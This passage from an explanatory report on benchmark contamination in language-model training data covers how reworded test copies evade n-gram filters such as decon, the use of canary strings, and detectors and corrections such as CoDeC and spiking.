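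Comparing Soofi S with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, gives a rough idea of the inflation. Before the correction, Soofi S led by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). It led by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and was 0.2 points behind on the harder MMLU-Pro. This suggests that the paraphrases caused much of the GPQA lead. But the two models' training data differed in other ways, and GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could account for several points.

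Deduplication could not have prevented this, since it leaves one copy of each paraphrase and does not limit the number of epochs.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results and found the same fault in its handling of three other benchmarks, which it had not used for evaluation. It now checks each dataset against a list of approved training portions, which would have stopped this leak. It also screens the final training data for n-gram overlap with its tests, but such a screen misses most paraphrases, as the experiments above show.

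The Decoder reports that project members see the incident as an argument for openness, since outsiders could find the error only because the data was public. A developer with private data could make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out.

### Evidence that rewording defeats memory

The MATH experiments described earlier seem to contradict these results, because models that had memorised exact copies of the test solved almost none of the reworded problems. If memory of a test does not carry over to new wording, altered copies in training data should be harmless.

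However, Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the originals and tested on rewordings. When reworded copies get past a filter, the model trains on the rewordings and the developer tests it on the originals. A failure in the MATH experiment does not show that a model would also fail in this case.

The direction alone probably doesn't explain the different results, since both experiments require a model to connect two wordings of the same problem. The models differ more. The MATH models were small and had trained on little text. Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 models had up to 13 billion weights and had already learned a great deal of language, including that "eats" and "consumes" can mean the same thing. They could therefore connect an answer learned with one wording to a question in another.

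The variety of the copies may matter too. A model that trains on 100 exact copies can lower its loss by memorising one string of text. Ten different rewordings share only the problem and its answer, so learning those lowers the loss more. The MBPP results fit this explanation: exact copies helped mainly with the seen questions, while altered copies helped almost equally with both halves. To test this, a researcher could train one copy of a large model on the original test and another on rewordings, then test both models on both versions.

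### What stricter matching removes

A developer could catch more altered copies by loosening the definition of a match, but the filter would then delete more legitimate text. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different MMLU questions about group theory, which each present two statements and offer the same options, from "True, True" to "False, True". The repeated options are enough for an n-gram filter to treat one question as a copy of the other.

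Embeddings have a similar problem. Among the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled with a cosine similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were duplicates, so a filter that deleted every row above this threshold would be wrong in 15–40% of cases and would still miss the duplicates below it. Using a language model to judge each pair leads to fewer mistakes, but it takes too much compute to do this for every possible pair in a large collection.

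Even with a perfect judge, the developer would have to choose between keeping duplicates and deleting useful training data. MBPP has about 420 tasks in the version that Spiesberger and colleagues used. If 4 in 10,000 training rows duplicate each task and no row duplicates two tasks, removing all the duplicates would delete about 17% of the data. The real figure would be lower, because many of the tasks are similar enough to share duplicates. But the deleted rows would include much of the material from which a model learns basic programming, and training on altered copies of MBPP also improved performance on HumanEval.

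The same applies to the question about pens. A filter that ignores numbers would remove every version of it, along with thousands of ordinary multiplication exercises. A model trained on the remaining data might score lower because it had less practice in multiplication, so the drop would be a poor measure of how much the leak had inflated the original score.

Removing semantic duplicates from the training data would also remove altered copies that developers add on purpose. The data for Soofi S includes reworded versions of high-quality web pages, question-and-answer versions, and translations between English and German. If a source page contains a test question, rewriting and translating the page can produce several altered copies of the question after the source collection has been deduplicated.

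## How can the last copy be removed, and how can the result be checked?

Decontamination can remove the copy of a test question that deduplication leaves. The usual method looks for n-grams (runs of words or tokens) that a training document shares with a test question. It finds most word-for-word copies but misses most reworded ones. Checks on the trained model can reveal heavy contamination, but they rarely detect a question that the model saw only once or twice.

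### How an n-gram filter works

The Olmo 3 team wrote a filter called decon, which other developers now use too. As *Olmo 3* describes it, the program works as follows:

1. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and, for reading tests, a passage. It then builds an index of the n-grams in these items.
2. It goes through each training document and looks up an n-gram at regular intervals. Most lookups find nothing, which keeps the scan fast.
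3. When it finds a match, it checks the neighbouring n-grams on both sides. It tolerates some mismatches, to allow for edits, but drops a test item after 11 of them.
4. It calculates the overlap O, the share of the question's n-grams that the document contains. Rare n-grams count for more than common ones.
5. It looks for the answer near the question. For a long question, the score is 0.75 × O plus 0.25 × the overlap for the answer. Short questions carry less weight, and short items must match more closely.
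6. It deletes the whole document if the score is high enough.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, used decon with a threshold of 0.85 and lengthened the n-grams for questions from the default of five tokens to eight, so that a match needs a longer overlap.

That change affects which edited copies the filter catches. Suppose a page contains a 40-word question and its answer, with one word changed in the middle of the question. If each word is one token, 31 of the 36 five-word n-grams still match, and the score is 0.75 × 31/36 + 0.25, or about 0.90. With eight-word n-grams, 25 of 33 match and the score is 0.82, so the filter doesn't remove the page. These calculations give every n-gram equal weight and ignore the adjustment for length. Neither setting would catch the 12-word question about pens with "items" in place of the second "pens", because only three of its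 five-word n-grams and none of its eight-word ones still match.

The filter can also keep a page that quotes a long question exactly but omits the answer, because the page scores 0.75 under these weights, below the 0.85 threshold. Keeping such pages is reasonable, since questions without answers usually raise evaluation scores much less than questions with them. But the answer may be on the next page of the same forum thread.

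Other filters delete only the matching passage and keep the rest of the document. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* describes a tool that looks for n-grams of up to 13 words and removes each match along with some of the surrounding text. This keeps more training data, but it may also leave in a worked solution further down the page.

### False positives and misses

Stock phrases and source material can cause false matches. Many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia, so a copy of the article matches the passage without containing the test question. Decon therefore gives the passage little weight.

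*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training collection, removes exam instructions and common words such as "the" before comparing 13-grams, and ignores any 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training portion. The question about pens is too short to contain a 13-gram. For problems in ordinary language, *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving model, requires an exact match of the complete statement and at least 12 content tokens. Both rules reduce false positives but miss more short or edited questions.

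Comparing whole rows has a different weakness. As in deduplication, it can miss a short question quoted on a long page. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* counts two training samples as a match at a Jaccard similarity of 0.95, but lowers the threshold to 0.80 if one sample comes from an evaluation. The lower threshold catches more edited copies of a complete row, but it doesn't help with the quoted question. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, also measures containment, the share of one text's n-grams that occur in the other. If a page quotes a question in full, all of the question's n-grams occur in the page, so its containment is 1 however long the page is.

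A programming error can make even a good matching rule fail. An early version of decon missed the reading test SQuAD v2 entirely because of a preprocessing bug. The corrected version found complete validation and test sets in the data for Olmo 3's midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage after the main pretraining.

To measure the effect of these leaks, the Olmo 3 developers ran midtraining with and without the contaminated documents. Removing them lowered scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD and on the mathematics test Minerva, but not on every contaminated benchmark. The model scored higher on GSM8K with the filtered data, even though the unfiltered data contained the whole test, possibly because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the evaluation. The score drops may overstate how much the leaks inflated results, because the filter also removed material from the benchmarks'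 training portions, including more than 60,000 examples for DROP.

The amount of text removed is usually tiny. The K2-Horizon developers report removing 88,625 documents, and no dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another training collection, reports 243 matching documents out of about 62 million. Neither count is good evidence about paraphrases or translations.

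A developer that says it decontaminated its data may have done so for only some benchmarks and training stages. The K2-Horizon developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. The Olmo 3 developers filtered the data for midtraining and long-context training but not the main pretraining data, because models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

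### Canary strings

Another way to find copies is to search for canary strings, the markers that some benchmark makers put in their test files. This search can also catch discussions that include the string but quote no question word for word. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, popularised the method in 2022.

The string protects a question only while the two are in the same row. If a program splits a marked file into one row per question and the string is in the header, a search for the string deletes the header and keeps the questions. A forum user who quotes a question will also rarely copy the string with it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, attaches its string to every item in the unpublished part of the test. This protects the items if the file is split, but not if someone quotes them without the string.

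Many benchmarks have no string to search for. *Excess Separability* lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU among them. The method also depends on developers knowing about the strings and acting on them, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out.

Some developers don't filter by canary string. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string. Google has confirmed that it filters by other means, and a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google searches for the text of benchmark questions. This also catches quotations that lack the string, but only for benchmarks that Google knows to look for. A model that reproduces the string has not necessarily trained on the benchmark, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation.

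### Following one test through a pipeline

Suppose a collection contains two identical files, each with all 1,000 questions of a test, and 300 web pages that each contain a different question. Of these pages, 200 give the exact question and answer, 50 give the exact question without the answer, and 50 reword the question and give the answer. That makes 2,300 copies. The developer trains on the source with the files three times and the source with the web pages four times.

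1. **Decontamination:** A filter like decon deletes both files and the 200 pages with exact questions and answers. This leaves 100 copies.
2. **Deduplication:** The remaining pages are all different, so all 100 stay.
3. **Mixture weighting:** Four passes over these pages produce 400 exposures.
4. **Shuffling:** The exposures spread out over the run, but there are still 400.

The table shows what happens when the developer changes the pipeline.

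| Pipeline | Copies left | Exposures | Different questions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| No deduplication | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| No repeated sources | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No decontamination | 1,300 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| Neither decontamination nor deduplication | 2,300 | 7,200 | 1,000 |
| Canary search instead of the filter, whole files | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Canary search instead of the filter, files split into rows | 1,300 | 4,200 | 1,000 |

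Leaving out deduplication makes no difference here because the filter has already deleted both files. It would matter if the pages the filter missed had copies. With ten near-identical versions of each page, the model would get 4,000 exposures instead of 400. Leaving out shuffling changes none of the counts. Without decontamination, shuffling would not break up the surviving file, because it is a single row.

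The order of the first two steps can matter too. By default, NVIDIA's tool ignores n-grams that occur more than ten times, presumably because they are likely to be stock phrases. If the collection held 12 copies of the test file, the tool would ignore every question. Deduplicating first would leave one copy, which the tool could then clean.

Deduplicating whole documents before decontamination can also remove an altered copy. Suppose two long, nearly identical pages quote the same question and answer, but one has enough words changed to escape the filter. If decontamination comes first, the altered page always survives. If deduplication comes first and keeps one page at random, half the time it keeps the exact copy, which the filter then deletes. Removing repeated lines should come after decontamination, because it can delete the question the filter would have matched and leave the answer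 behind.

Decontamination should also come before any rewriting or translation, because the filter can miss altered copies. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of web text translated into 36 languages. Its developers filtered the English documents before translating them for a training experiment, but they did not filter the released collection, so a test question on one English page could reach a model in dozens of languages.

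### Searching the data again

After these steps, a developer can search the final training data and count every exposure, including repeated passes. In the example above, a search for exact questions would find 50 copies and 200 exposures but miss the reworded pages.

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) also describes a way to find partial copies, using the search engine Infini-gram mini to look for passages from songs and books in a large text collection. Starting at each word, the program searches for a five-word passage and extends it for as long as the collection contains an exact match. It then calculates what share of the work these matches cover. The same method would show which test questions are still partly present in a collection.

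The second search should use a different rule from the filter, because the same rule would miss the same copies. A developer can also put known copies of test questions, some of them altered, into a sample of the data and count how many the filter removes. This check would have exposed the fault that made decon miss SQuAD v2.

### Detectors that score single rows

Anyone without access to the training data has to test the model itself. Shuffling defeats the order test, but not detectors that score each row separately. The simplest uses the average log-probability of the row's tokens. Another, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few to which the model assigns very low probability. A third divides the log-probability by the row's compressed length, so that repetitive text does not look memorised just because it is easy to predict.

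These detectors work poorly at low copy counts, as the earlier Hubble results for the loss suggest. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei and colleagues tested four of them on the larger Hubble model, again with MMLU questions and a scale on which 0.5 is chance. The detectors scored 0.53 to 0.56 for one copy, 0.68 to 0.79 for 16, and almost 1 for 64 or more. Even comparing the model with a twin that had not trained on the test gave 0.53 for one copy.

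Access to a model's internal activity may not help much either. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that uses this activity and scored 0.54 for one copy and 0.52 for two. Because deduplication leaves few copies of each question, it makes leaks harder to detect with these methods too.

### A detector that uses examples in the prompt

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a detector called CoDeC, which scores a whole dataset:

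1. It computes the average log-probability of each row on its own.
2. It puts one or more randomly chosen rows from the same dataset in front and computes the figure again.
3. The contamination score is the percentage of rows that became less probable.

Examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help the model by showing it the format and topic. If the model has memorised the dataset, they help little and may disrupt its recall. A test based on this difference does not depend on row order, and 100 rows are enough for a stable score.

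Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models whose training data is public. They measured how often a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one. This happened 99.9% of the time with CoDeC, 75.7% with the average log-probability, 78.5% with Min-K% and 89.6% with the compression-based method.

This does not mean that CoDeC detects 99.9% of leaked benchmarks. The known datasets were parts of the training corpora, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news, so the two groups differed in more than whether the model had seen them. If only 100 of a test's questions had leaked, as in the pipeline example, the leak would be much harder to detect.

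A high score also doesn't prove that the model trained on the test. A model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also had high scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues therefore treat a high score as a sign that a model relies on patterns specific to a dataset, which it could have learned from similar data. For a very varied dataset, even a score near 50% is not evidence of contamination.

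### Detection in reasoning models

Detection is less reliable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models and tested ten detectors on them. Some detectors worked at first but became less accurate after further training of a kind that is routine for these models, even though the inflated scores largely remained. When the contamination came at the end of a reasoning model's training, most detectors did little better than chance.

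One reason is that the models also became more confident on similar questions they had not trained on. Detectors that look for unusual confidence then have little difference to measure. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model has not trained on the evaluation data.

### Planting questions to correct a score

Wei and colleagues propose spiking, a method developers can use to estimate what a model would have scored without contamination (*Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination* is the conference version of their paper). Before training, the developer adds some test questions to the training data, each copied a known number of times, and leaves others out. After training, the developer runs a detector on both groups and fits a curve that converts the detector's output into P, the probability that a question was in the training data.

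The simplest correction gives each question a weight proportional to 1 − P, so that likely leaks count for less. This goes wrong if the leaked questions are harder than the rest, because the remaining questions are then too easy. A second correction also estimates Q, the probability that a clean model would have answered correctly, from another model's confidence in the right answer. Each question then contributes

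P × Q + (1 − P) × y,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly, but P is 0.8 and Q is 0.3, the question counts as 0.44 of a correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this with the Hubble models, which include a matching model trained without the leaked questions to provide the true score. They simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, with a random 30% leaked. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

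| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| Less weight for likely leaks | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Correction with P and Q | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Correction helped most where contamination was heavy. With one copy, it made little difference or made the results slightly worse, but the uncorrected error was already small.

The correction with P and Q was less consistent when the leaks depended on question difficulty. When only hard questions leaked, with many copies of each, it reduced the error from 29.2 to 15.4 points. When only easy questions leaked, it raised the error from 0.5 to 11.2 points, because the model would have answered most of them correctly without the leak. A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked can't tell in advance whether the correction will help.

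Ten planted questions were enough to estimate P, but estimating Q took several hundred questions. A developer may not need to plant questions from every test. With heavy contamination, a curve fitted on planted Wikipedia passages reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points, using only the weighting method, but it did not help with 16 copies.

The simulation covers only exact copies, and the Hubble models did not go through reasoning training. If that training hides the traces that detectors rely on, the estimate of P may become useless, even though the developer knows which questions were planted. The developer also has to plant the questions after decontamination and deduplication, because those steps would otherwise delete them or reduce 16 copies to one. Repeated passes have to be counted as additional copies.
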